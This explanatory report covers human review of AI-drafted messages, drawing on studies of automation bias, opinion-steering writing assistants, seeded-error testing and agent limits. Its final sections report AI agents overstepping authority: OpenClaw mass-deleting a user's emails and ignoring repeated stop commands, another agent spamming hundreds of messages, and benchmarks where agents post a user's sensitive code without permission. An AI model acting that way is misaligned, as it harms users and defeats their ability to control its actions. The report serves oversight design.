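*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three "forcing" designs, in which people had to click to see an AI's advice, decide for themselves before seeing it, or wait 30 seconds for it. The study's 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one lower in them. The AI was simulated, and its advice was right three times in four. Other participants saw the advice and an explanation immediately, and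 some had no AI.

When the AI gave wrong advice about which ingredient to remove from a meal, people who saw the advice immediately followed it 64% of the time. The three forcing designs cut that to 48% and raised correct choices from 8% to 27%, with about equal results for each design. But people without AI chose correctly 49% of the time on the same meals.

Forcing did not improve results across all the meals combined. Judging by the averages, people did slightly worse under forcing when the advice was right, though the difference was uncertain. In an inbox where 98% of drafts have nothing seriously wrong, a small loss on the good ones could outweigh the gain on the bad. People also found the forcing designs more complex, and the more they liked or trusted a system, the worse they tended to do when its advice was wrong. A company that chose its approval screen based on reviewers' preferences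 could easily pick the least effective one.

Forcing also helped some people more than others. When the advice was wrong, people who enjoy effortful thinking got the whole answer right 11% of the time, up from 2%. The rest went from 3% to 6%, which may have been chance. Both groups got much better at spotting the ingredient to remove.

A 30-second delay before approval is the easiest safeguard to add but also the easiest to waste, because the reviewer can look at her phone until it ends. If it applied only to the day's 30 refund replies, it would take 15 minutes in total.

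A question that reviewers must answer is harder to ignore. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people five writing tasks, such as summarising a news article. An AI produced a plan and a draft for each task, and three of the plans contained a planted error. Before giving a final judgement, participants had to say what the AI had assumed in one step of its plan, work out what would happen if the most important step changed or failed, or do both. Asking about assumptions reduced overreliance the most and didn't add to mental effort. Asking both questions was ineffective or even harmful. Participants thought the what-if question was more helpful, so here too their preference was a poor guide to what worked best.

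For the kettle reply, a useful question would be "What does this reply assume about when the customer bought it?" The reviewer can answer only by looking at the order. Asking her to confirm a key fact works the same way if the draft leaves that fact out. She has to open the order record to type the purchase date, but she can copy the $40 straight from the reply. A box marked "I have checked this message" is weaker still, because she can tick it without checking. Software can compare the dates itself, though, so a company should save these questions for matters that need her judgement, and vary them before her answers become automatic.

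### How a draft steers the person editing it

A more basic concern than missed errors is that the reviewer starts from the AI's draft, so she has less freedom than the Edit button suggests. She may remove every false statement and still send a message she would never have thought of writing.

*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 1,506 Americans wrote a post about whether social media is good for society. A third had no help. The others saw suggestions from GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, instructed to argue either for or against social media. They could accept a suggestion word by word, ignore it or ask for another. Participants with the favourable model were about twice as likely as unassisted writers to argue that social media is good, and those with the critical model were about twice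 as likely to argue that it is bad. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those who had used the favourable model said social media is good for society, compared with 35% of the unassisted writers.

Haste explains part of this shift, since people who wrote quickly moved furthest towards the model's side. But those who took four to six minutes to write five sentences still moved about half as far. Most participants didn't notice the slant, and only 10% of those who agreed with the model and 30% of those who disagreed said its suggestions were unbalanced.

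Bhat and colleagues reanalysed 1,291 of these writing sessions to see how it happened. The critical model repeatedly suggested text about addiction and bullying, the favourable one suggested text about global connections, and the essays took up the same topics. In their own interviews, one participant had planned to write mostly about the benefits but accepted critical suggestions because "they weren't wrong". Some participants rejected a suggestion but then argued against it, so it still determined their subject. Nearly all the participants felt in control because they could always change the text, although the model determined which ideas appeared on the screen.

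*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes a larger study, published in *Science Advances*, of 2,582 people in two experiments. In the first, suggestions in favour of standardised testing moved people's opinions by nearly half a point on a five-point scale. Opinions also moved among the roughly 30% who accepted none of the suggested words. Reading the same arguments as a list had less effect. In the second, the researchers measured opinions weeks beforehand and tested four other topics, including the death penalty and fracking. They warned some people about the bias before writing and told others afterwards, but opinions shifted just as much. Warnings may work better in other tasks. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports that they reduced the bias people picked up from an AI system in a task without writing.

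In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) used ordinary versions of Claude, ChatGPT and DeepSeek rather than models built to take sides. In their main study, 1,501 British adults each wrote paragraphs on three political proposals. A model then wrote its own version from the writer's numerical rating, bullet points or full paragraph, and the writer had to edit it until it reflected their opinion. Participants changed the text only 23% of the time, and mostly in small ways.

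More than 10,000 readers, who knew nothing about the AI, then rated the paragraphs. They rated the same writers as 7.8 points out of 100 more confident and 4.5 points more extreme when the paragraphs were AI-assisted. Most writers said they didn't want to seem more extreme. In a follow-up with 669 people, on-screen warnings that AI tends to do this did not reliably change how often participants edited or which version they preferred.

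Writers preferred the AI version to their own in 63% of cases, often because they thought it expressed their opinion better. That is a fair reply to the objection, but it is hard to say people exercise full discretion when they approve a text that misrepresents them in a way they say they dislike.

All of these experiments were about public issues, and Science News Explores' *Sneaky* suggests that it may not matter much when AI completes simple emails. A draft has little room to influence the reviewer of a parcel update. It has more in a reply to a complaint, because the company could refund, exchange, repair or apologise. If the draft is a well-written refusal, the reviewer will probably ask whether the refusal is correct and may never think of offering a repair.

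One remedy is to ask the reviewer for her decision before she sees the draft. In the meal experiment, deciding first reduced overreliance about as much as the other forcing designs did. Röttger and colleagues found about half as much distortion when the model worked from the writer's own paragraph as when it worked from a rating or bullet points. A one-line decision is less than a full paragraph, so it may protect her less, but it takes a few seconds and the company can limit it to messages that involve a choice.

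### Two screens for the kettle refund

Both screens below show the reviewer the same draft, which promises a $40 refund. The first is a bad one.

| Part of the screen | Bad screen | Improved screen |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | "Refund reply ready to send" | Her email, the order and the returns rule, with a choice: refund, refuse or offer something else |
| Recipient | "Customer" | Full name and address, marked as matching the order, with a picture of the kettle |
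| Message | First two lines and "Show more" | Full text as she will receive it, opened once the reviewer has chosen |
| Effect | None | "Promises $40. Bought 40 days ago. Returns accepted for 30 days." |
| Evidence | "The customer qualifies under our returns policy", written by the model | Links to the order record and the exact line of the policy |
| Buttons | Large Send, which Enter also triggers, with Edit and Discard in a menu | Send, Edit and Discard at equal size, with none selected |
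| After Discard | A compulsory reason and an empty page | A blank reply beside her email, or a colleague to pass it to |
| After approval | Later changes go out under the same approval | Any change to the text, amount or recipient cancels the approval |

On the bad screen, the reviewer can finish in three seconds, and the model's explanation gives her a reason not to look further. On the improved screen, she sees the purchase date before the apology and the refund. If she chooses "refuse" and the draft that opens offers a refund, she will notice the mismatch. She may still decide to return the $40 to a customer whose kettle failed after 40 days. In that case she chooses "refund", reads the reply and sends it as a deliberate exception.

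## Testing whether reviewers catch errors

The improved refund screen shows the reviewer the purchase date, but she can still approve the draft without checking the date. The log then records her name, the time and her approval, as it would after a careful check. A company can't identify these rubber-stamp approvals from the log, so it has to see what the reviewer does with a draft it already knows is wrong.

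### Four bad drafts among eighteen

In 2025, Biro and colleagues tested 20 primary care doctors from 13 clinical sites around Baltimore and Washington on 18 patient messages in a simulation, according to PcMED Project's summary of the study, *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal Messages?* Each message came with an AI-written reply, which the doctor could edit or send unchanged. Four of the replies contained errors. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists them: a misspelt drug name, out-of-date advice about COVID-19 vaccines, a reply that overlooked urgent signs of a blood clot, and a reply that mistook a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, for a stomach bug.

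At least 13 of the 20 doctors (65%) missed each error, and on average each doctor missed two thirds of the errors. One doctor corrected all four, and the other 19 each sent at least one reply with an error in it. Depending on the error, 35% to 45% of the doctors sent the draft unchanged, so at least a fifth must have edited it and left the mistake in.

In a survey afterwards, 95% of the doctors called the drafts helpful, 90% trusted them and 75% thought they were safe to use. A hospital relying on such a survey would have concluded that its review step was working.

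Two of the four errors were omissions. A kind reply about stomach viruses can be entirely true, so a doctor can only catch the problem by noticing what the reply should have mentioned, and five of the 20 doctors did. Customer service drafts can have the same flaw. If a customer writes that her kettle gave her an electric shock, a draft that grants the refund could be correct in every sentence and still not tell her to stop using the kettle.

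A sample of twenty doctors in one region is too small and too local to give a reliable error rate for other reviewers. The doctors may have been less careful because no real patient was waiting for an answer, although people also tend to take more care when researchers are watching. Still, if the inbox reviewer missed two thirds of serious errors, an average of about 2.7 of the day's four bad drafts would be sent.

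People can catch errors much better when they have something to check against. *For the record*, a review of software that writes clinical notes from speech, cites research in which human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Someone correcting a transcript can compare it with what the speaker said, whereas Biro's doctors had to work out that the reply didn't fit the symptoms.

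### What clinicians do with drafts in real inboxes

Clinicians answering real patients look far less passive. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (Mandal and colleagues, 2025) studied ten months of computer logs from 75 healthcare professionals at a large New York health system, who used only 19.4% of the drafts. NYU Tandon's article on the study, *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings*, explains that the professionals could start with the draft, start from scratch or use the ordinary reply screen. Starting with the draft took a median of 331 seconds, compared with 355 for writing from scratch.

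*Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages* (Garcia, Ma and colleagues, 2024) followed 162 clinicians at Stanford for five weeks in 2023 and found that average use of the drafts was 20%, ranging from 11% among primary care nurses to 44% among clinical pharmacists. Time spent reading and writing didn't change significantly, though the clinicians reported less mental load and less exhaustion. At UC San Diego, according to *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication*, doctors with access to drafts spent longer reading, took as long to reply and sent longer replies, so they weren't simply approving the drafts unread.

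When clinicians use an AI draft, they usually edit it. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses to patient messages* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) compared 23 studies. At one site it covered, clinicians used 17.5% of drafts but sent only 2.6% with little or no editing. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* likewise describes a near-universal need for edits in live pilots.

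*How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026) estimated how much of that editing is unavoidable. The Dartmouth team took 146,000 exchanges between patients and clinicians and used a model to compare AI drafts, sentence by sentence, with the replies clinicians had written themselves. The best commercial draft contained 43% of what the clinician had said, but the clinician would have kept only 20% of the draft. The researchers combined those shares into a score of 0.26, which they read as 26% less editing than writing from scratch. One clinician's reply, used as a draft for another, scored 0.24. Much of the editing therefore comes from differences between clinicians, who would rewrite each other's replies about as heavily as they would the AI's drafts.

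The drafts also rarely asked about symptoms, a failure that editing alone may not fix. Clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of their replies, while the small open models in the study, given no special guidance, did so in 2%. Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies May Increase Primary Care Clinician Editing Burden* (2026) describes a 32-year-old woman taking medicine for acid reflux who wrote that she kept feeling sick. The AI draft suggested changing her diet, while her doctor asked whether she might be pregnant. Nobody in the Dartmouth study timed or watched clinicians editing, and the models date from 2025 or earlier, so its percentages are estimates of a workload that has probably changed since.

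These findings are compatible with Biro's because they concern different decisions. In New York and at Stanford, clinicians decided whether to start from the draft. In the simulation, doctors already had the draft in front of them, and Biro's team measured whether they found the mistake in it. A clinician can reject four drafts in five as too wordy and still trust the fifth too much. The live studies didn't include planted errors, so they didn't measure how many errors clinicians caught.

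Suppose a hospital's tool writes 1,000 drafts, of which 20 are seriously wrong, and clinicians start their replies from 200 of them. If they choose by length and tone, about four of the 200 will be wrong. If they then miss two thirds of the errors, 2.7 bad replies reach patients. Their discretion has kept 16 bad drafts out of use, but it hasn't helped the patients whose doctors started from the other four. The customer-service reviewer has less protection because she must approve or reject a finished reply to every email.

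In *Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025), nine eye surgeons in India answered common questions about cataract surgery, sometimes by writing from scratch and sometimes by correcting an AI draft. One surgeon read a draft telling patients they could wash their hair after a week. He would have told them to wait two weeks, but he left the advice unchanged because the draft was "not completely wrong".

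### Why reviewers stop looking

That surgeon's choice is a mild form of automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effect on clinical reasoning, describes a stronger form in an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. In the experiment, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms after seeing suggested ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82% to about 46% among the most experienced.

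Biro and colleagues think that good drafts made their doctors less vigilant, because people relax as a machine proves reliable. Errors appeared in 22% of the drafts in their simulation but appear in only 2% of those in the inbox. A reviewer there can go through 50 drafts between serious errors, and each sound draft gives her more reason to trust the tool. Newer models that make fewer mistakes would lengthen that interval.

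Approval fatigue is a separate problem, because it builds up with the number of requests whether or not the reviewer trusts the machine. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners who use AI agents and then surveyed 115 more about the agents' permission requests, such as requests to run a command. Practitioners examined a request more closely when the task mattered or the action could do damage, and less closely when they trusted the agent or were short of time. The researchers warn that a run of approvals may reflect fatigue, so software shouldn't treat it as a lasting preference. Yan's proposal that an agent offer an "allow" rule after several approvals could therefore turn approvals given out of fatigue into a standing permission.

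The practitioners were describing their own behaviour, which people don't always do accurately. Salerno and colleagues cite eye-tracking research that found a gap between how code reviewers said they read and how they actually read. Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands is better evidence on this point, since it recorded testers refusing fewer of them as the session went on.

A company needs to know whether its reviewers miss errors because of automation bias or fatigue, since the remedies differ. Automation bias would show up even on the first draft of the morning, and the company could respond by asking for the reviewer's decision before she sees the draft. If the problem is fatigue, she would catch a smaller share of errors as the day goes on, and the best response is to send her fewer drafts.

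A reviewer's belief about how often the tool errs can also affect how much she checks. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) had AI reviewers check AI-written business briefs, each with nine figures, against company filings. When told that the drafting model erred ten times less often than it really did, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it knew the true rate. These reviewers were software following stated costs, so the experiment is weak evidence of how people behave. But a manager who tells staff that the tool is "almost never wrong" gives them the same reason to check less.

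### What edits, discards and timings can tell a company

Most companies will start with numbers that their software already records. The share of drafts sent without edits is the easiest to collect and perhaps the easiest to misread, since a good draft needs no edits. If 2% of drafts contain serious errors and the others need no changes, a perfect reviewer sends 98% unedited, while a reviewer who approves everything sends 100%. At 200 drafts a day, that is a difference of four drafts. Sharma's surgeons left 76% of their drafts untouched, yet other surgeons, who didn't know how each answer had been produced, rated that group's answers as more accurate and more complete than handwritten ones. They judged 7 of the group's 144 answers harmful, compared with 14 of the 144 handwritten ones.

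Edit distance counts the characters someone would have to add, delete or replace to turn the draft into the message that was sent. Researchers like it because a computer can calculate it for thousands of messages, but it treats all characters alike. Rewriting a greeting can take forty character edits, while changing "we can refund you" to "we can't refund you" takes two, even though only the second changes the decision. A reviewer who wants to look busy can therefore score well by tidying greetings. The Dartmouth result is another reason for caution, because two competent clinicians would edit each other's replies heavily even if neither had made a mistake.

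A discard rate depends as much on the drafts as on the reviewer. In New York, the use of drafts rose from 12% to 20% as the hospital refined its instructions to the model, which isn't evidence that the clinicians had become careless. The system also wrote drafts for every incoming message, including the 80% that never got a reply, so an ignored draft often meant only that no reply was needed. A reviewer who discards four good drafts a day has the same discard rate as one who correctly discards all four bad ones.

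An overall rate can also hide that reviewers approve some kinds of cases without properly checking them. The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, looked at employers who used AI to score job applicants and relied on hiring managers to review the scores. It often saw evidence that managers chose among the higher-scoring applicants but were unlikely to look at the lower-scoring ones at all. An inbox reviewer could similarly read every refund reply carefully but approve anything that looks like a parcel update with little or no checking. Reporting each measure separately for each kind of message would reveal this.

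Approval times can give firmer evidence that a reviewer isn't reading the drafts, but not that she is. At 240 words a minute, a 150-word draft takes about 38 seconds to read, not counting time spent on the customer's email or the order. In five seconds she can read about 20 words, so she can't have read the whole draft if she approved it that quickly, and 100 such approvals in a day are good evidence of rubber-stamping. Reading all 200 drafts once at that speed takes just over two hours.

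A long review time proves much less than a short one. The clock keeps running while the reviewer answers the phone, which is why Garcia and colleagues left out any gap longer than 3,000 seconds. Some reviewers also read ten drafts in a row and then approve all ten, which produces nine very short times that don't reflect how long they spent reading. And a reviewer can read every word and still miss the error. Sharma's surgeons spent an average of 28 seconds on each draft they could edit directly, and about 50 on those they changed, which leaves roughly 21 for each one they didn't. The drafts were only about 60 words long, so 21 seconds was enough to read them, and no timing test would have flagged the surgeon who let the hair-washing advice stand.

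Managers are also most tempted to reward speed. In Lijo's mathematical model of checking, a worker who believes the tool is ten times more reliable than it is finishes each task about 12 minutes sooner, but the company has lost 33.5 minutes by the time it has dealt with the extra errors. The exact figures depend on Lijo's assumptions, including an average of five minutes to find an error and ten hours to fix one that gets out, but the direction of the effect doesn't. If a reviewer suddenly gets faster, the manager should find out why before praising her.

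### Planting errors on purpose

Seeded errors directly test whether the reviewer catches mistakes, which none of these numbers does. The company places a known mistake in a draft to see whether she finds it, and never sends the mistake. The ICO's *Human review*, part of the regulator's guidance on auditing AI systems, suggests a similar option, "mystery shopping" exercises that give reviewers deliberately misleading information to make sure their input is meaningful.

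Suppose the company plants two errors a day among the 200 drafts, and after 25 working days the reviewer has caught 30 of the 50. Her catch rate is 60%, but the sample is small, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 46% to 72%. At 60%, she misses about 1.6 of the day's four real errors, or 400 a year, though the true number could plausibly be from 1.1 to 2.2 a day. In the earlier calculation of when review pays for itself, a 60% catch rate gave a threshold of $83. Across the confidence interval, the threshold ranges from $69 to $108.

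Fewer seeds give a much vaguer answer, as the table shows for a reviewer who catches 60% in every case:

| Errors planted | Errors caught | 95% interval for the catch rate | Real errors getting out each day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 31% to 83% | 0.7 to 2.7 |
| 20 | 12 | 39% to 78% | 0.9 to 2.5 |
| 50 | 30 | 46% to 72% | 1.1 to 2.2 |
| 200 | 120 | 53% to 67% | 1.3 to 1.9 |

With ten seeded errors, the company can check whether the reviewer is approving everything blindly, but it can learn very little else. Testing for fatigue takes more than 50. If she caught 18 of 25 in the mornings and 12 of 25 in the afternoons, chance alone could plausibly explain the difference.

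Alongside the catch rate, the company should record how many good drafts the reviewer delayed or made worse over the same period, because a reviewer who discards every draft catches all the planted errors. The volunteers who used the Cumulative Consent Ledger, for example, approved fewer unsafe requests but also refused a few more legitimate ones.

Tests with planted errors give misleading results when those errors differ from real ones. A wrong name in the first line, for example, is easy to plant but also easy to find. Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in psychology papers to test AI reviewing tools, and says in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* that nobody knows how they compare with the errors in real papers. The safest errors to plant are the company's own past mistakes, taken from complaints and mixed in roughly the proportions in which they occurred.

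That mixture should include omissions, which are hard to plant. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, built a set of clinical notes with one fact missing from each. When they tried to remove a fact completely, only 71 of 126 attempts passed their checks. Most of the rest failed because the fact still appeared somewhere else in the note or the text no longer read naturally. Someone who deletes the safety warning from the kettle reply should check that the signature doesn't repeat it.

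Planted errors should be rare. Adding two a day raises the share of bad drafts from 2% to about 3%, which a reviewer is unlikely to notice. If the company planted errors at the rate in Biro's simulation, she would soon learn to expect them and be more alert than in an ordinary week, so the test would overstate her usual catch rate.

### Keeping the test safe and fair

The worst outcome of a test is a draft with a planted error reaching a customer. A label telling the mail system to hold the message is not enough protection, because one software update could break it. It is better to copy an email the company has already answered, plant the error in a new draft reply to the copy, and give that draft no working route to any outside address. If the reviewer approves it, the test records the approval and nothing else happens. The company should also keep test drafts out of any data it uses to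 improve the tool. Under the ICO's guidance, organisations should prevent reviewers' actions from introducing errors into an AI system, and approving a test draft could do so as easily as a careless edit.

Hospitals have less room for such accidents, so a simulation like Biro's may be the better choice even though doctors may behave differently in one. A live test would also take a doctor's attention from a waiting patient, and a false message about a sick child could distress the doctor.

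Reviewers should know that the company plants errors, but not when. Secret testing would probably best show how people normally review, but they would find out sooner or later and have good reason to resent it. Telling them could skew the results, since they may read more carefully while the test lasts. If the company runs the test all year, any extra care becomes part of the job.

The results can easily become a way of punishing people. A reviewer who catches six seeds out of ten may have a true catch rate of 31% or 83%, so ranking two employees on ten seeds each is close to random. Her score also depends on how many drafts her employer gives her, how long she has and what the screen shows her. It is fairest to use the results first to judge the review step as a whole. Individual results are useful as feedback if she is shown her mistake straight after approving a seed, including the purchase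 date she overlooked. If her job depends on the score, she will start looking for seeds, warning colleagues about them and discarding anything doubtful, and the test will stop measuring her ordinary work.

### When the catch rate is low

If 40% of the planted errors get through, the company should first look at which ones the reviewer missed. A reminder to be careful would probably add little, since Biro's doctors were trained professionals who knew that their job was to review the drafts, and they still missed errors. If the reviewer misses wrong dates and sums, ordinary software can check those. If she misses errors that only the order record reveals, she probably isn't opening it, and the screen should show her the relevant line.

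More time helps if the reviewer is already looking in the right place. Lijo's model uses a rule from search theory, the mathematics of looking for hidden things, that each extra minute catches the same fraction of the remaining errors. If two minutes leave 40% of errors undetected, four minutes leave 16%. For the 30 refund replies, which contain three of the day's four bad drafts, the extra two minutes per reply cost $30 in total and stop about 0.7 more errors, or roughly $42 per error. Giving every draft in the inbox four minutes would cost $208 for each additional error stopped, and the reviewer would need more than 13 hours a day. The rule does not hold for a reviewer who never opens the order record.

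Buying a more accurate drafting tool may help less than the company hopes. In Lijo's model, a well-informed worker responds to a more accurate tool by checking less, and the share of bad drafts getting out stays the same until the tool is so accurate that checking is no longer worthwhile. Making each check quicker lowers that share. No one has yet tested these predictions on people, but they suggest adding links to the order record, which would speed up checks, before buying a more accurate tool.

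A second AI model can catch some of what the reviewer misses. The best tool found 71 of Litvak's 100 planted errors and the worst found 30, but together the tools found 93 because they tended to miss different ones. The seven that every tool missed were all omissions. Fox and colleagues found the same weakness in models that check clinical notes, which did little better than guessing when a fact was missing. The models improved when they first listed the facts from the consultation and then looked for each one in the note. But the more sensitive version still flagged only 37% of the notes with an omission, along with 6.2% of the complete ones. At that rate it would hold up about 12 good replies a day in the inbox. According to Fox and colleagues, Biro's doctors caught omissions about as often as factual errors, so the reviewer should still check for omissions herself.

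If none of this raises the rate enough, the company can stop using the tool for the riskiest kinds of message. The ICO suggests planning in advance to switch to manual work when results drop below an agreed level, and it also asks for caseloads that reviewers can manage. Handling refund replies manually would mean an employee writing 30 emails a day, which would take two and a half hours at five minutes each.

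Dropping the review because it catches so little makes sense only for messages that are nearly always right or do little harm when they are wrong. A long run of approvals doesn't prove that messages are nearly always right. In Lijo's example, where an error takes ten hours to fix, checking is worthwhile until the error rate falls below about 0.85%. To be 95% sure the rate is that low, the company needs 352 drafts in a row that a reviewer has checked and found free of errors. That number assumes the reviewer catches every error. If the reviewer catches only 60% of them, the company needs nearly 600.

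After any change, the company should plant another 50 errors. If the reviewer then catches 40 instead of 30, a gap that large would occur by chance only about three times in a hundred.

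## Limiting and stopping an agent that sends messages on its own

Reviewers can only catch errors in the messages they see. The inbox rules already let the tool send parcel updates without review, and owners of consumer agents often let them send much more. For messages sent without review, the company or the owner has to limit in advance what the agent can send, and needs a way to stop it. Many people set the limit by typing an instruction such as "confirm before acting", but an instruction of that kind failed in February 2026.

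### The inbox that OpenClaw cleared

Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, works on making AI systems do what people intend. She had connected her email to OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on its owner's computer and takes orders through chat apps. In posts that Willison (2026) reproduces, she says she asked it to suggest which emails to archive or delete and added, "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox held more text than the model could take in at once. OpenClaw therefore compacted the conversation, replacing the history with a short summary, and by Yue's account her instruction disappeared in the process.

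OpenClaw then began deleting emails. A screenshot of the chat shows Yue asking at 6:00 p.m. what it was doing, writing "Do not do that" at 6:01, telling it to stop at 6:02 and writing "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept running commands, including one labelled with a note to keep looping until it had cleared everything old. Yue could not stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini that hosted it and shut down its processes. According to Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*, the agent later reported that it had trashed or archived hundreds of emails.

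The agent also wrote that it remembered Yue's rule and had now saved a "hard rule" in its memory file to show a plan and get approval before acting. But the model reads that file as text, just as it read her first instruction, and nothing forces it to comply. Yue's explanation may also be incomplete. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that she had earlier deleted every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's files, and thought she might have missed one.

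### Why a summary drops the rule

An experiment supports Yue's diagnosis. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, gave an agent an inbox and tools for listing, reading and deleting emails, and told it not to act until instructed. The agent ran on gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download. Before compaction, it deleted nothing in any session. After compaction, the researchers sent a message such as "continue", which did not authorise deletions, and the agent deleted emails in 30 of the 100 sessions.

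The summary kept the rule in only 25 of the 100 sessions. Deletions occurred in 30 sessions, 28 of which were among the 75 where the summary had dropped the rule. In the other two, the agent broke the rule even though it was in the summary. Repeating the rule right after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions to 13, but didn't eliminate them.

Stronger models also lose rules when their context is compacted into a summary. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and other models on long programming tasks, one of which came with three rules against cheating. On average, the first summary left out about one of the three rules, and by the tenth, about two were missing. In real sessions between people and coding agents, summaries dropped instructions about how to work and what to avoid about six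 times as often as descriptions of what to build. An agent can recover much of its task by rereading its own files, but a rule that the user typed into the chat may not be recorded anywhere else.

A test on a small inbox won't reveal this problem if the conversation never grows long enough to need compacting. Suppose each customer's email, the order record and the reply together take up 1,000 tokens, the word fragments that models process. At 25 drafts an hour, the customer-service tool would take four hours to reach 100,000 tokens, the point at which Wang's agent compacted. A rule that someone typed at nine in the morning could be gone by one o'clock. The company can avoid this by starting a new session for each email, with the rules at the top.

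Wang and colleagues also built a program that picks out a user's rules, stores them apart from the summary and adds them back after compaction. It kept more than 90% of the rules, while ordinary summaries kept 17% on average. When the researchers asked the model to choose between following and breaking a rule, it still chose to break it 4% to 7% of the time.

### When agents overstep and when they ask

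Agents also overstep on short tasks. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 44 real cases in which an agent went beyond its user's request, and built 286 tasks from them. Each task specifies the user's instruction, what counts as finishing, and which actions the user did not authorise. In one, the user wants help with a programming error and tells the agent to consult a forum, and the agent posts the user's sensitive code there in a reply. The test software didn't block such actions, but the agent could always finish the task without them and could ask a simulated user for guidance.

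The researchers ran GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 in three harnesses (the software that gives a model tools and runs its steps). Agents took unauthorised actions in 19.2% of 6,864 runs, and the rate ranged from 10.5% to 26.6% depending on the combination of model and harness. Giving the models more time to reason made almost no difference. The rate was also about the same, at 19.1%, in runs that completed the task.

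Zhang and colleagues conclude that a user who delegates five tasks can expect the agent to overstep in one. That rate is probably too high for everyday errands, because they built their tasks around situations that had already led agents astray. But they counted only the unauthorised actions they had listed in advance.

In 87 matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressures, such as a vague instruction or an urgent-looking item next to the real task, than when someone had planted a malicious instruction (23.5% of runs versus 17.6%). A limit that applies only when software detects an attack would therefore miss much of the problem.

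Agents that asked the user something before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the rest. This doesn't prove that asking prevented the overreach, since the agents chose when to ask. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested this kind of choice by giving ten models 156 short scenarios, each with an instruction, some context and a proposed action. The model could act, ask permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. Three computer science students labelled the same scenarios, and the table compares four of the models with the students' majority view.

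| Model | Acted when the students would not | Held back when the students would act |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.2% | 29.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 36.5% | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.8% | 19.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 58.8% | 25.8% |

The students agreed with each other only moderately, so these figures measure disagreement with three people more than error. Pochampally's other results matter more for messages. Twelve pairs of scenarios differed only in whether other people would see the result, just as saving a draft differs from sending it. This difference barely changed how often the models acted.

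The models also asked the user less often when they had to act than when they only judged a proposed action. Pochampally turned 48 scenarios into tasks that the models had to carry out with tools, and the rate of asking fell for all ten models. For Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, it fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. The two tests differed in several ways, so the cause is unclear, but a model's answers about hypothetical emails are a poor basis for choosing a tool.

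Explicit rules worked much better. When the right decision followed from a written policy, the three models Pochampally tested made it 97% to 100% of the time. "Ask before promising any refund above $50" is therefore a far better instruction than "use your judgement". But these were short tests with the rule in the model's context, and it may drop out of context over a long day.

### Limits outside the model

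A limit is enforced when software outside the model applies it regardless of what the model writes. In an example from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI (2026)*, the software around an office assistant rejects any email to an outside recipient that the user hasn't confirmed, and any action on more than 100 items at once. Opening confidential material, however, only lowers the agent's score in training, so the agent should learn to avoid it but can still do it. A limit on batch size also needs a running total. Yue's agent was searching for emails 20 at a time, so a 100-item limit would have let each batch through.

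The simplest way to limit an agent that sends messages is to give it a credential, the digital key a program uses to sign in to a service, that can't send. Some mail services let the owner issue one that can only save drafts. If the service doesn't offer that, the company can write a small gateway program that holds the full key and accepts only finished drafts from the agent. Either limit works only if the agent has no other way to send. An agent with a browser signed in to the mailbox could click Send, and one that can run commands on the computer might find the key. According to OpenClaw's security guide, its agents run commands without approval prompts by default, a deliberate choice for a single trusted owner. The guide advises owners to start with the smallest access that works.

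If the agent has to send messages, the gateway can restrict the recipients. For customer service, it can take the address from the customer's own email and ignore any address that the agent supplies. Bloomberg Law's *AI Agent Goes Rogue, Spamming OpenClaw User With 500 Messages* (2026) reports that Chris Boyd, a software engineer in North Carolina, gave OpenClaw access to his iMessage account, and it sent him and his wife more than 500 messages and spammed random contacts. According to OpenClaw's *Security*, an agent with the messaging tool can send across conversations and chat services unless the owner restricts it.

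A recipient list wouldn't have helped Robb, because Muse was supposed to answer Usman, and the harm came from the home address in the message. So the gateway also has to check the content and hold any message that contains a street address or a sum of money.

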